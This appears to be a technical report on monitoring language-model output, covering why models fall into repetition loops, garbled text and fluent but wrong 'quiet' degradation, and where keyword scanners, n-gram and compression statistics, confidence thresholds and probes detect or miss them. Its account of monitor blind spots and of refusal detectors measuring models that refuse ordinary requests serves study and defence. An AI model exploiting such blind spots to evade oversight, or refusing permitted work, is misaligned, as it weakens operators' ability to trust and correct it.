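# Can keyword scanners and internal monitors miss repeated or degraded model output? Detection limits and layered monitoring

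## Degraded output, why models loop, and the kinds of monitor

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its output is degraded when it is worse than what the same model normally produces for the same request. Operators run automatic monitors on these models. Some monitors search the text for listed words, while others read the numbers that the model computes internally. This report examines whether such monitors detect degraded output and which forms they miss. It covers failures that arise in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to provoke them.

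In a repetition loop, the model keeps repeating a word, phrase or pattern without making progress. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model had to continue an encyclopedia passage about a lunar crater. The model wrote a sentence about the crater's age, then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated that sentence until the sample ended.

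Garbled text contains characters, words or syntax that do not belong, such as a few Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) includes an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Continuing a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 generated, under one setting, the claim that the animals "speak huge, beautiful, paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing".

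Quiet degradation leaves no such mark. The output is fluent but less correct, more forgetful or less useful than usual. Suppose a model that reliably lists the five colours of the Olympic rings starts to add purple, in the same neat format. A reader who doesn't know the right answer won't notice the error. Even a reader who does know it can't tell from the error alone that the model has degraded, because a weaker model might have added purple all along. To tell, the reader has to compare the answer with the model's normal output.

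### How a model produces text

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model takes the prompt and everything it has generated so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoding rule then picks one token to append to the text. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that no step in this process checks a whole paragraph for repetition.

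The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If $u_l$ is the score of token $l$ and $t$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_l = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(u_{l'}/t)}$$

If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.9% at 0.1. Temperature zero means greedy decoding.

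Generation ends when the decoding rule picks a special end-of-sequence token. If that never happens, the serving program cuts the response off at a token limit the operator has set.

### Why loops sustain themselves

A model predicts each token from the preceding text, including its own output, so repeating a sentence changes the probability that it will appear again. Xu and colleagues measured this change by feeding a model up to 100 consecutive copies of a sentence and recording the probability of each token in each copy. With "I love oranges", for instance, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With further copies, the average probability rose almost continuously until it levelled off. Strings of random words also showed the effect, so it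 does not depend on the sentence making sense. The probability rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

Greedy decoding can then fall into a loop. It builds a sentence out of probable tokens, and sentences of this kind reinforce themselves most. Once the sentence is in the context, a second copy becomes more likely, and if that appears, a third becomes more likely still. After a few rounds, the next word of the copy is the top candidate at every step, so the model never picks the end-of-sequence token. Human writers almost never repeat a sentence directly after itself. Xu and colleagues found such repetition in only 0.02% of cases in a large collection of Wikipedia articles.

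How often a model repeats itself depends heavily on the decoding rule. Holtzman and colleagues generated passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, produced such endings in 73.66% of passages, against 0.28% for human text. Plain sampling reduced the rate to 0.22%, but the text became incoherent. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, and at a share of 95% the rate was 0.36%. These figures come from a 2019 model and don't indicate the rate in current ones. Their explanation of the gap has lasted. People avoid stating the obvious, so human text keeps moving through words of middling probability, while greedy decoding ends up producing text that no person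 would write.

Decoding can only be part of the cause, since it picks from probabilities that the model has learned. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of the repetition to the training objective. Standard training rewards the model for giving high probability to the next token of a human text, but puts little weight on which token ranks highest, and greedy decoding uses only that token. It also scores one token at a time after a human-written beginning, so the model isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. In the paper's greedy output, 43% of word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Adding a training penalty for probability placed on tokens that had already appeared reduced repetition.

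That result shows that the penalty works, but not quite that the objective was at fault. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such remedies succeed because they all discourage the model from learning the repetition in its training data. They sorted several datasets by how repetitive the texts were, trained a GPT-2 model on each slice, and found that more repetitive slices produced more repetitive models. They also trained a model on Wikipedia text while hiding a random portion of the repeated word sequences from its attention mechanism, which looks back at earlier words. This reduced the share of duplicate word pairs in greedy output from 47% to 10%, compared with under 4% in human text. Hiding randomly chosen words instead reduced it only to 38%. Hiding the repeated sequences also made the model somewhat worse at predicting real text.

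The two accounts are compatible. Likelihood training teaches a model whatever patterns are in its data, including repetition, and once the model starts repeating, each repetition makes further repetition more likely. Li and colleagues also found that repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but only slowly after that. A 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a good deal under greedy decoding.

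### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became rarer as developers trained models on cleaner instruction data, but returned with reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens at least 20 times.

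Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperature. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the output of a larger one, looped in 30%, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. This gap is the main evidence that errors in learning contribute to looping, because a student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. The student also looped more often on hard problems (51% of responses) than on easy ones (13%).

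Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which errors in learning cause loops. One begins with a step that is hard to learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student model cannot tell the correct step from four other plausible ones, it learns to spread the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the old fact is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so greedy decoding restates it every time it reaches this point. More generally, greedy decoding picks an easy action with probability $p$ over a hard one that the model confuses among $n$ options whenever $p > (1-p)/n$.

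The other requires only a small error that persists, even when no step is hard. A model that should treat several options as equal slightly favors one, and it tends to favor the same one when it faces the choice again. In one real trace, the model made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake, several times in a row.

To isolate these mechanisms, the researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through simple graphs, where they could label every move as progress or as a return to the start. Repetition reinforced itself, as in the earlier work on sentences. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the probability of repeating the loop rose towards 1 as the loop continued.

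Higher temperature eliminated most loops in both the graph task and the real models, but Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap. The random draws let the model leave a loop but don't correct its wrong probabilities. On the graph task with a hard step, a model running at temperature 1 needed 67.4 moves on average, while a perfect learner would need 24.6. The real student models also still produced longer responses than their teacher at high temperature. The researchers acknowledge that it is uncertain how closely the graph task resembles a real chain of reasoning, but the measurements on the real models do not depend on that resemblance.

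### What can take the place of a loop

If a change of settings removes loops, the underlying problem may appear in another form. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied what models do when they run out of knowledge. Their main test had 95 questions that ask for a list, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. The prompt called for 25 items, although no list had more than 15. They sorted each item into correct, repeated or hallucinated (plausible but false). Between repetition and hallucination they place what they call degenerate text, which follows a fixed pattern with slight variations, such as a column of web addresses that differ only in their last letters. Such text is also a repetition loop by the definition used above.

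Small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger models and those with more training repeated less and invented more. When asked about made-up people and works, models with fewer than a billion parameters invented answers about 15% of the time, and larger ones did so more than 30% of the time. Within a single response, the order was reversed, with lists typically starting with correct items, then moving to invented ones and ending in repeats. The wording of biographies of obscure people also became less varied as the text got longer.

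The temperature experiment by Ivgi and colleagues matters most for monitoring. When they raised the temperature of a 12-billion-parameter model, it repeated less but hallucinated more and produced fewer correct items. An operator who raises the temperature to stop loops will see fewer of them, but some of the new output may be fluent and wrong, which is close to quiet degradation and much harder to detect from the text. The exchange may not be one for one in every system. Asking for 25 items pushes a model to make something up, although the pattern persisted when the researchers removed the number from the prompt. Their models date from 2024 or before, and the largest, Llama 3 70B, often stopped early instead of inventing more items. They did not test the penalties on repeated tokens that many services apply.

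### What a loop costs

A loop takes more computing than an answer of ordinary length, right or wrong, because it usually runs until it reaches the token limit. If a typical answer takes 400 tokens and the limit is 4,096, one loop uses about as many generation steps as ten answers and gives the user nothing useful.

A looping request can also slow the service for other users. Serving software handles many requests together on the same graphics processors, and each request occupies memory until it finishes. A looping request uses more memory with every token, which leaves less for the others. A summary on the developer news site daily.dev of a post from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes a system that converts page images to text. Fewer than 3% of its requests looped, but they lengthened the processing of the whole batch by over 42%. This is a second-hand figure from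 one kind of workload, and the effect elsewhere will depend on the token limit and on how the software groups requests. George He, in *Engineering Insights*, also names repetition loops among the main causes of isolated service disruptions at LlamaIndex, another document-processing business, and adds that unconventional document formatting made them worse.

According to the same daily.dev summary, standard benchmarks measure answer quality but not how often a model loops. Two models with nearly equal scores could therefore have very different running costs.

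### Repetition that belongs

Good text often repeats itself, so a monitor cannot raise an alarm at every repeat. Computer code reuses variable names, structured data has the same field names in every record, and a long article about New York has to repeat the name. Li and colleagues quote a Wikipedia passage on the uniforms of generals in which one rank "wore two rows of nine buttons in groups of three" and another wore two rows of eight in groups of two. The second half has nearly the same wording as the first but adds new information. Users may also ask for repetition, as when a teacher wants the same sentence printed thirty times for a handwriting sheet.

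Repetition is a failure when the output stops making progress. A list of 200 different towns makes progress even if every line begins with the same four words, but a list that keeps returning to the same six towns does not. Counting repeated words will not always separate the two, so *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026), a study of alarms for repetition loops, used a language model to read each suspect response with its prompt and decide whether the repetition was a failure. People then reviewed those decisions for the test data.

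Counting can also fail in the other direction. In one trace that Pipis and colleagues describe, the model stopped making progress well before it settled into a verbatim loop. It first derived the same fact several times in different words.

### The kinds of monitor, and how to score them

What a monitor can catch depends first of all on what it reads.

| Monitor | What it reads | Example of an alarm |
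|---|---|---|
| Keyword scanner | The text, for listed words, phrases or patterns | A listed phrase appears |
| Text statistic | A number computed from the output | The share of repeated word sequences passes a threshold |
| Model judge | The prompt and response, read by a language model | The judge rules that the response is stuck |
| Activation monitor | Numbers the model computes internally as it generates | The internal pattern resembles that of past failures |
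| Service-level test | The running system's answers to a fixed set of requests | The answers are worse than a reference |
| User reports | Complaints and ratings | Complaints about one model rise sharply |

The most common activation monitor is a probe, a small and usually linear classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, which are called activations. Some monitors don't fit neatly into one row of the table. For example, De Negri and colleagues also test rules that look only at the length of a response, and others that use the probability the model assigned to each token it produced. Loops tend to stand out on that second measure because the model assigns their tokens high probability.

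Any of these monitors can be judged by its detection rate, the share of failing responses that set it off, and its false-alarm rate, the share of healthy responses that set it off. In a made-up example, a service produces 1,000 responses, of which 20 contain a repetition loop and 980 are healthy. A monitor raises an alarm on 18 of the loops and 49 of the healthy responses, so its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, about one in four, are real. When healthy responses far outnumber failures, even a low false-alarm rate can leave the staff who review alarms with mostly healthy text.

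Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms on healthy responses. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The 20 loops and 980 healthy responses form 19,600 pairs. If the loop has the higher score in 18,620 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. A monitor that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. An operator still has to choose a threshold. De Negri and colleagues use a separate set of responses to find the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within a chosen limit, then keep that threshold fixed for the test.

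The last term, onset, is the position of a failure's first token. Suppose one of the 20 loops begins at token 1,200 and runs to a limit of 4,096. An alarm at token 1,100 is an early warning, and the service can stop or restart the response before the user sees any of the loop. An alarm at token 1,500 detects a loop already under way but can still save about 2,600 tokens of computing. An alarm at token 4,096 saves none, yet all three alarms count equally toward the detection rate.

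## Keyword scanners and what they can match

A keyword scanner checks text against a prewritten list. The entries may be plain strings, such as "I cannot help", or regular expressions, which are patterns that each match many strings. For example, the regular expression `colou?r` matches both "color" and "colour" because the question mark makes the "u" optional.

### From text to alarm

The scanner first normalises the text so that trivial differences in typing don't prevent a match. It typically converts everything to lower case, reduces runs of spaces to one, and replaces variant characters with a standard form. Leaving out one of these steps can distort the results. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, searched the answers of three small models for refusals, using phrases such as "I can't". One model sometimes wrote the phrase with a curly apostrophe, which a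 computer stores as a different character from the straight one. In a set of 360 answers, the original pattern missed 20 of 91 refusals for this reason alone. All 20 were answers to prompts about North Koreans, so the model appeared to refuse these prompts only 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans. With the pattern corrected, the ratio rose to 1.76.

Normalisation doesn't cover every variant, so keyword lists also include some variants as separate entries. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) lists "I cannot", "I can not" and "I can't" separately.

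The next step is to match the text against the list. Searching separately for each entry would be slow with a long list. In 1975, Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published an algorithm that finds all entries in a single pass. It arranges them in a tree, where entries with the same beginning share a branch, and follows the branches as it reads each character of the text. When the next character doesn't fit, the algorithm jumps to the longest ending of the text so far that is also the beginning of an entry. Suppose the list contains "cannot help" and "help desk", and the text is "I cannot help desk staff". After matching "cannot help", the algorithm jumps to the branch for "help" and finds "help desk" without rereading anything. Once the tree is built, the search time depends on the length of the text and the number of matches, so adding entries adds little to it.

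Finally, the scanner applies its rule for raising an alarm, which often requires only a single match. The refusal detector in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) has patterns for statements of inability, references to policy, ethical disclaimers and warnings about misuse, and it marks a response as a refusal if any one pattern matches.

Chat services usually send a response in small chunks while the model is still generating it, and a phrase can be split between two chunks. If one chunk ends in "I can" and the next starts with "not help", a scanner that checks each chunk separately will miss the phrase. The Aho–Corasick algorithm avoids this if the scanner saves its position in the tree between chunks. A simpler program can keep the end of the previous chunk and search it together with the new one. In both cases, the user may have read most of the phrase before the match is complete, unless the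 service holds some text back.

Partial text also causes false alarms. A rule that checks for unclosed code blocks will flag every block the model hasn't finished writing. *Operational detectors (15)*, a documentation page for a small open-source monitoring library, suggests that code-generation services turn this rule off for that reason.

Scanners remain popular because they need no model call, so they can examine all of a service's traffic with little compute. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports that, in a system that classifies security logs, a single model call took a median of 0.31 seconds, while a guardrail that made three calls in sequence took 14.14 seconds. Faster models would shorten that delay, but a pattern match would still be far quicker.

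Scanners are also easy to audit, since every alarm can be traced to one entry. Kashif and colleagues ran HurtLex, a dictionary of hateful and offensive words, over the refusals they had collected, and it flagged all of them. The cause was the entry "can", which matched because the program had split it off from "can't". Without that entry, HurtLex flagged 21% of the refusals in one dataset and 25% in the other.

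### Repetition has no vocabulary

Suppose a user asks when a museum opens, and the model writes "The museum opens at nine on weekdays." 200 times. A keyword scanner raises no alarm at the first copy or the 200th, because none of these words belongs on a list of warning signs and the later copies add nothing new to match. If a phrase is no longer than the sentence and appears anywhere in the 200 copies, it also appears in the first two, so a scanner whose entries are all this short gives the same result for two copies as for 200.

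The operator could add the museum sentence to the list, but the scanner would then flag a normal answer that gives the opening time once, and the next loop would repeat some other sentence. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ sequences of ten words, and even if nearly all of them are nonsense, far too many remain to list. A list of particular words can't describe repetition, because repetition is a relation between parts of the text and can involve any words.

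Regular expressions in their original form don't solve the problem. Their repetition operator lets `(ab)*` match any number of copies of "ab", but whoever writes the pattern has to specify the block. Liu, Çakar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* that patterns built only from joining, alternatives and repetition are equivalent to finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one character at a time and has no memory except its current state. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise.

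The strings that contain an immediately repeated block do not form a regular language if the alphabet has three or more letters. For example, "abcbcb" contains such a block, because "bc" follows itself, but "abcbabc" does not. To prove the claim, suppose an automaton accepts exactly the strings with a repeated block. Swapping its accepting and rejecting states gives an automaton that accepts exactly the repeat-free strings. Let $n$ be its number of states. Axel Thue proved that repeat-free strings over three letters can be arbitrarily long, so at least one has $n$ or more letters. While reading the first $n$ letters of that string, the automaton passes through $n+1$ states, counting the starting state, so it must visit some state twice.

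Let $y$ be the part of the string that the automaton reads between these two visits, so that the whole string is $xyz$. Reading $y$ returns the automaton to the same state, so it must also accept $xyyz$. But that string contains $y$ twice in a row, so it isn't repeat-free, and no such automaton can exist. Repeating a middle section this way is known as the pumping lemma. The argument needs a third letter because with only two, every string of four or more letters contains a repeat, and checking the length would be enough.

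A real monitor would use a stricter rule, since even the word "glass" contains a repeated letter, but the proof still works. If the rule requires a block of at least 20 characters to appear at least ten times in a row, we can pump $y$ until there are 200 copies of it. Twenty copies of $y$ form a block of at least 20 characters, and the 200 copies repeat that block ten times in a row.

Context-free grammars, which are more powerful, can't describe the set of strings with a repeated block either. Kjos-Hanssen (2022) gives a proof in *Maximal automatic complexity and context-free languages*. These grammars can describe, for example, the set of all correctly nested brackets.

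These results concern strings of unlimited length, but no response can exceed the token limit. So an automaton could in principle recognise repetition in every possible response, but it would need too many states to build.

### Finding exact copies

Many pattern engines therefore go beyond the original theory and offer backreferences, which match another copy of whatever an earlier part of the pattern matched. In the pattern `(.{20,})\1{9}`, the parentheses capture any block of at least 20 characters, `\1` matches the same block again, and `{9}` requires nine such copies in a row. This pattern finds the museum loop without containing any of its words.

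According to *On Practical Regular Expressions* (2014), matching with backreferences is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Liu and colleagues note that the standard engines of Python, Perl and Java accept backreferences, while the default engines of Go and Rust omit them to guarantee that matching time grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

The pattern above can be slow even on ordinary text. An engine that tries every starting point and every block length checks about 128 million combinations in a healthy response of 16,000 characters. If the operator limits the block to 20–200 characters, the number falls to about 2.9 million.

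If the block length is limited, the operator doesn't need backreferences. A small program can compare each new character with the one $d$ places earlier, for every distance $d$ up to 200, and count consecutive matches. The museum sentence and the space after it have 38 characters, so ten copies produce 342 consecutive matches at $d = 38$. The program stores only the last 200 characters and one count per distance, so it suits streamed text, but it will miss a loop that repeats a 600-character paragraph.

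Both methods find only exact copies. If an agent fills pages with "Attempt 1 failed, so I will try again. Attempt 2 failed, so I will try again" and so on, neither method finds a match because the number changes each time. A looser pattern could allow a gap of a few characters between the copies, but it would also match normal records that repeat the same field names. Ivgi and colleagues observed web addresses with different endings, which cause the same problem.

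Loosening a pattern will not make it catch a paraphrase. In one reasoning trace, Pipis and colleagues saw a model derive the same fact several times in different words before it began to loop verbatim, and a backreference would have found nothing to match until the loop began. *Operational detectors (15)* therefore describes two detectors, a rule that looks for the same sentence three or more times and a semantic detector that looks for ideas repeated in new wording. Measures based on word sequences or compression tolerate small changes better than a backreference does.

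### Garbled text

Scanners are much better at catching characters from the wrong script. Unicode numbers every character and groups characters by script, so one pattern, `[\u0E00-\u0E7F]`, covers the whole Thai block. The rule should flag even one such character rather than require a large share of them, because three stray Thai characters in a 2,000-character answer make up only 0.15% of the text but are a clear defect to an English reader.

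A scanner rule can't catch anything until someone thinks to write it. Anthropic, for example, added a test for unexpected characters after a fault in 2025. An operator who has seen only unexpected Thai characters could write a rule for Thai and miss Cyrillic. A more general rule would flag any script that isn't in the prompt, but it would also flag the correct answer to "How do you write thank you in Thai?" and a physics answer that uses Greek letters. *Operational detectors (15)* includes a check of this general kind and advises multilingual services to turn it off. A service could instead apply the rule only where it expects a single language, or exempt translation requests, but garbled output can then go unnoticed wherever the rule doesn't apply.

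A script check also misses garbling within one script, such as German words in an English answer. Even a spelling dictionary would accept the "paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing" that GPT-2 attributed to its unicorns, because every word is English.

### Wrong answers and refusals

Keyword scanners miss quiet degradation because the wrong answers contain only ordinary words and digits. A model might add purple to the colours of the Olympic rings, or give 17 × 24 as 418 instead of 408. Putting "purple" on the scanner's list would also flag correct answers about grapes. Matching words can't show whether an answer is right for the question, or whether the model's answers have become worse over time.

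Refusals are a partial exception. A model that starts refusing ordinary requests has become less useful, and a keyword scanner can look for the few standard phrases that models tend to use when they refuse. Researchers often count refusals this way, and some have compared the results with human judgment. These comparisons show how well keyword filters work when the wording is predictable.

Agreement between string matching and human annotators varies across studies. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), string matching agreed with annotators on 90.0% of responses to a set of 450 prompts, while WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 96.3%. The comparison left out the hardest cases because it covered only responses on which the annotators agreed with one another. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the detector's patterns agreed with the majority of three annotators on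 80.0% of 200 responses. The detector labelled half the responses as refusals, more than the annotators did.

A scanner that looks for refusal phrases can raise false alarms because those phrases can also appear in helpful answers. Kashif and colleagues checked 67 flagged responses by hand and found that 63 were refusals. The other four were substantive answers with the phrase in the middle. All 54 responses with the phrase at the start were refusals, so the position of a match can help identify false alarms, at least for the one model that produced all of these refusals. The researchers did not estimate the miss rate from a random sample, although they searched for other refusal phrases and found none.

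A narrow list can be very precise. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports 4 false positives among 751 flags for a detector that searched for terms such as "undefined" and "no solution" in answers to problems with no valid solution. However, a language model helped review the labels, and the paper no longer bases its main results on this detector. By contrast, HurtLex flagged 85% to 90% of the ordinary answers in the study by Kashif and colleagues, even without the entry "can". Many of the prompts concerned mental health and nationality, and HurtLex contains "disorder" and "political".

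The error rate therefore depends on how closely a list fits the wording of particular models on a particular task. An operator can't assume the same rate for a new model without checking again. These figures also don't apply to loops, which have no standard phrases and are therefore much harder for a list to match.

### Counting a known word

Scanners can also reveal a change that no single response shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins and other creatures into their metaphors. A single "goblin" in a response is harmless, so an alarm for each match would have been useless. The problem was how often the word appeared, which OpenAI measured across many responses before and after a release. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

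OpenAI counted these words because a safety researcher had suggested them. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and the company began to check for verbal habits. The researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked for both words to be included. The increase did not look alarming then, and the company returned to it months later, when the words had become even more common.

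By then, the count also helped OpenAI find the cause. Responses in the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select, made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of the traffic. OpenAI then found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favored answers with creature words.

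A search of the training data for GPT-5.5 added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of overused words. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

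## Text statistics and model judges

OpenAI could count "goblin" because a researcher had suggested the word. A monitor can calculate a text statistic from any model output without such a suggestion.

### Measuring repetition

Most measures of repetition count n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens. Welleck and colleagues defined a measure called seq-rep-n, the share of a text's n-grams that repeat an earlier one:

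$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Suppose a model writes "the cat sat ." three times, and count the full stop as a word. The 12 words form 11 two-word sequences, of which only four are distinct: "the cat", "cat sat", "sat ." and ". the". So seq-rep-2 is $1 - 4/11$, or 0.64. Any other four different words repeated three times would give the same result, so the measure catches loops even when their words are not on any keyword list.

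It can also be high for normal text. For example, a user who asks for the opening hours of ten shops might get a numbered list with lines such as "1. The shop in Leeds is open from nine to five on weekdays." Each line has a different number and town, and the user needs all ten. The list contains 149 two-word sequences, but only 50 are distinct, so seq-rep-2 is 0.66. Any threshold low enough to catch the three cat sentences would also flag the shop list.

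A loop in changing words has the opposite effect. "The total is even. So the sum is divisible by two. That means two divides our answer." These sentences state one fact three times, but all 19 two-word sequences are distinct, so seq-rep-2 is zero. Counting longer sequences helps with the list but not with the paraphrase:

| Text | seq-rep-2 | seq-rep-4 | seq-rep-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat sat ." three times | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0 |
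| "the cat sat ." 50 times | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| List of ten shops | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0 |
| One fact in three wordings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every ten-word stretch of the shop list includes a new number or town, so seq-rep-10 doesn't flag the list but still flags the long loop. However, it detects repetition later. Three copies of the cat sentence contain only three ten-word sequences, all different, so the monitor needs more copies before it can flag the repetition.

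Paraphrased loops matter most in reasoning models. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that these models repeat ideas before they repeat wording. A detector that used the models' internal states found a warning signal, on average, more than 40 sentences before the text began to repeat. An n-gram count finds little repeated wording in that stretch.

A related measure, rep/ℓ, counts single tokens. It is the share of tokens that already occurred among the $\ell$ tokens before them:

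$$\text{rep}/\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\,r_t \in \{r_{t-\ell},\dots,r_{t-1}\}\,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\ell = 4$, the three cat sentences score 8/12, or 0.67. With $\ell = 3$ they score zero, because each repeated word last appeared four places earlier. The look-back therefore has to be at least as long as the repeated passage. But a long look-back also counts every recurring "the" and "of", so even healthy prose scores above zero.

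The repeated-n-gram rule counts how many times the latest n-gram has occurred. De Negri and colleagues convert that count, $c_t$, into a score of $1 - 1/c_t$, so 20 occurrences give 0.95. Pipis and colleagues labelled loops with a rule of this kind. Unlike a share, an n-gram's count never falls, so a long report that ends every chapter with the same disclaimer will eventually cross the threshold.

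Researchers have also written rules to detect particular kinds of loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) uses two. The first looks for a block of 5 to 40 tokens repeated verbatim at least three times at the end of the output. The second ignores list markers, capitalization and extra spaces, and looks for four identical lines in a row. The second rule doesn't flag the shop list, because the towns differ, but it does flag a list that gives Leeds four times under four numbers. According to the paper, an output that passes both rules may still be incomplete or wrong.

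Compression offers a measure that doesn't require a choice of $n$. Programs such as gzip and zlib shorten a file by replacing a repeated stretch with a brief reference to its earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks most. Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* gives the formula used in OpenAI's speech-recognition software:

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{length of text}}{\text{length of compressed text}}$$

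Two hundred copies of the museum sentence from the previous section total 7,600 characters and compress to fewer than 200 bytes, a ratio of more than 38. Small changes between copies raise the compressed size only a little. A healthy table with the same field names in every row also compresses well, so it can cause a false alarm.

Some systems combine several measures. *LoopGuard* (2026), a method for breaking loops during generation, checks whether fewer than 20% of the tokens are unique, whether the compressed text is at most 12% of its original size, and whether the repetition shows signs of persisting. The last condition prevents a brief repeat from triggering it. The paper reports that these thresholds consistently separated loops from healthy text on its own benchmarks. The 20% limit would need checking elsewhere, because the share of unique tokens falls in any text as it grows longer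 and common words recur.

### Confidence moves in two directions

A model's probabilities provide another signal. At each step the model assigns a probability $p_t(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how widely it spreads them:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. Negative log-probability depends only on the token that the decoding rule picked:

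$$u_t = -\log p_t(r_t)$$

A monitor averages either number over a window of recent tokens. Both averages fall during a loop because the next token becomes easy to predict. De Negri and colleagues turn the average into a score between 0 and 1 by computing $1/(1+\text{average})$, so high confidence gives a high score.

Garbled text can lower the score, whereas a settled loop raises it. If every token in a passage had a probability of 0.99, as in a settled loop, the average negative log-probability would be 0.01 and the score 0.99. At a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.59. For a run of stray tokens with a probability of 0.001 each, it is 0.13. An alarm for scores above 0.95 would catch only the loop, and an alarm for scores below 0.2 would catch only the stray tokens, so an operator who wants to catch both needs two thresholds.

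Entropy and negative log-probability can also give different signals for a garbled token. Suppose the model assigns 99% probability to "the", but sampling picks a Thai character. Entropy is low because one token has nearly all the probability, while the negative log-probability of the sampled character is very high. If a software fault has corrupted the probabilities themselves, neither measure will necessarily rise, because the wrong token may appear likely.

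Since 2022, OpenAI's speech transcription model Whisper has used two thresholds to decide when to redo a transcription. Whisper processes a recording in 30-second segments, and an error in one segment can spoil the next. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the software first transcribes a segment at temperature 0. If the text's compression ratio is above 2.4 or its average log-probability is below −1, the software tries again, raising the temperature in steps of 0.2 up to 1.0. A ratio of 2.4 means that the text shrinks to about 42% of its length when compressed, which suggests repetition. An average log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%, a sign of low confidence in the transcription.

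The confidence test usually misses loops, because their tokens are probable, but the compression test catches them. Garbled words can get through the compression test and still fail the confidence test.

Evidence on how much this fallback helps is mixed. In the paper's comparison, adding it to beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate texts at once, did not change the word error rate on any of the seven test sets. Beam search may already have removed most of the loops that would have triggered it. The paper also lists repeat loops among the remaining errors. But when the GDELT Project, which analyses news media, turned the fallback off in a test on a television broadcast, repeated text replaced more than half the transcript.

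Retrying at a higher temperature can stop a loop without correcting the output. The GDELT Project quotes Whisper's creators as saying that output at higher temperatures is less likely to loop "but is also less likely to be correct". Ivgi and colleagues found the same tradeoff in text models. A monitor that only counts loops would record every retry that stops a loop as a success.

Outside developers can still get Whisper's statistics. OpenAI's documentation page *Create transcription* shows that the hosted version returns a compression ratio and an average log-probability for each segment. In the page's sample output, a sentence about a beach has a compression ratio of 1.24 and an average log-probability of −0.29, both well within the limits.

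### Language identification

Confidence isn't the only way to look for garbled text. A language identifier estimates which language a passage is in, often from short character sequences such as "sch" or "the". In a simple version, the program has a table of how frequent each sequence $g$ is in each language $L$, and picks the language that makes the passage most probable:

$$\hat{L} = \arg\max_L \sum_{g} \log P(g \mid L)$$

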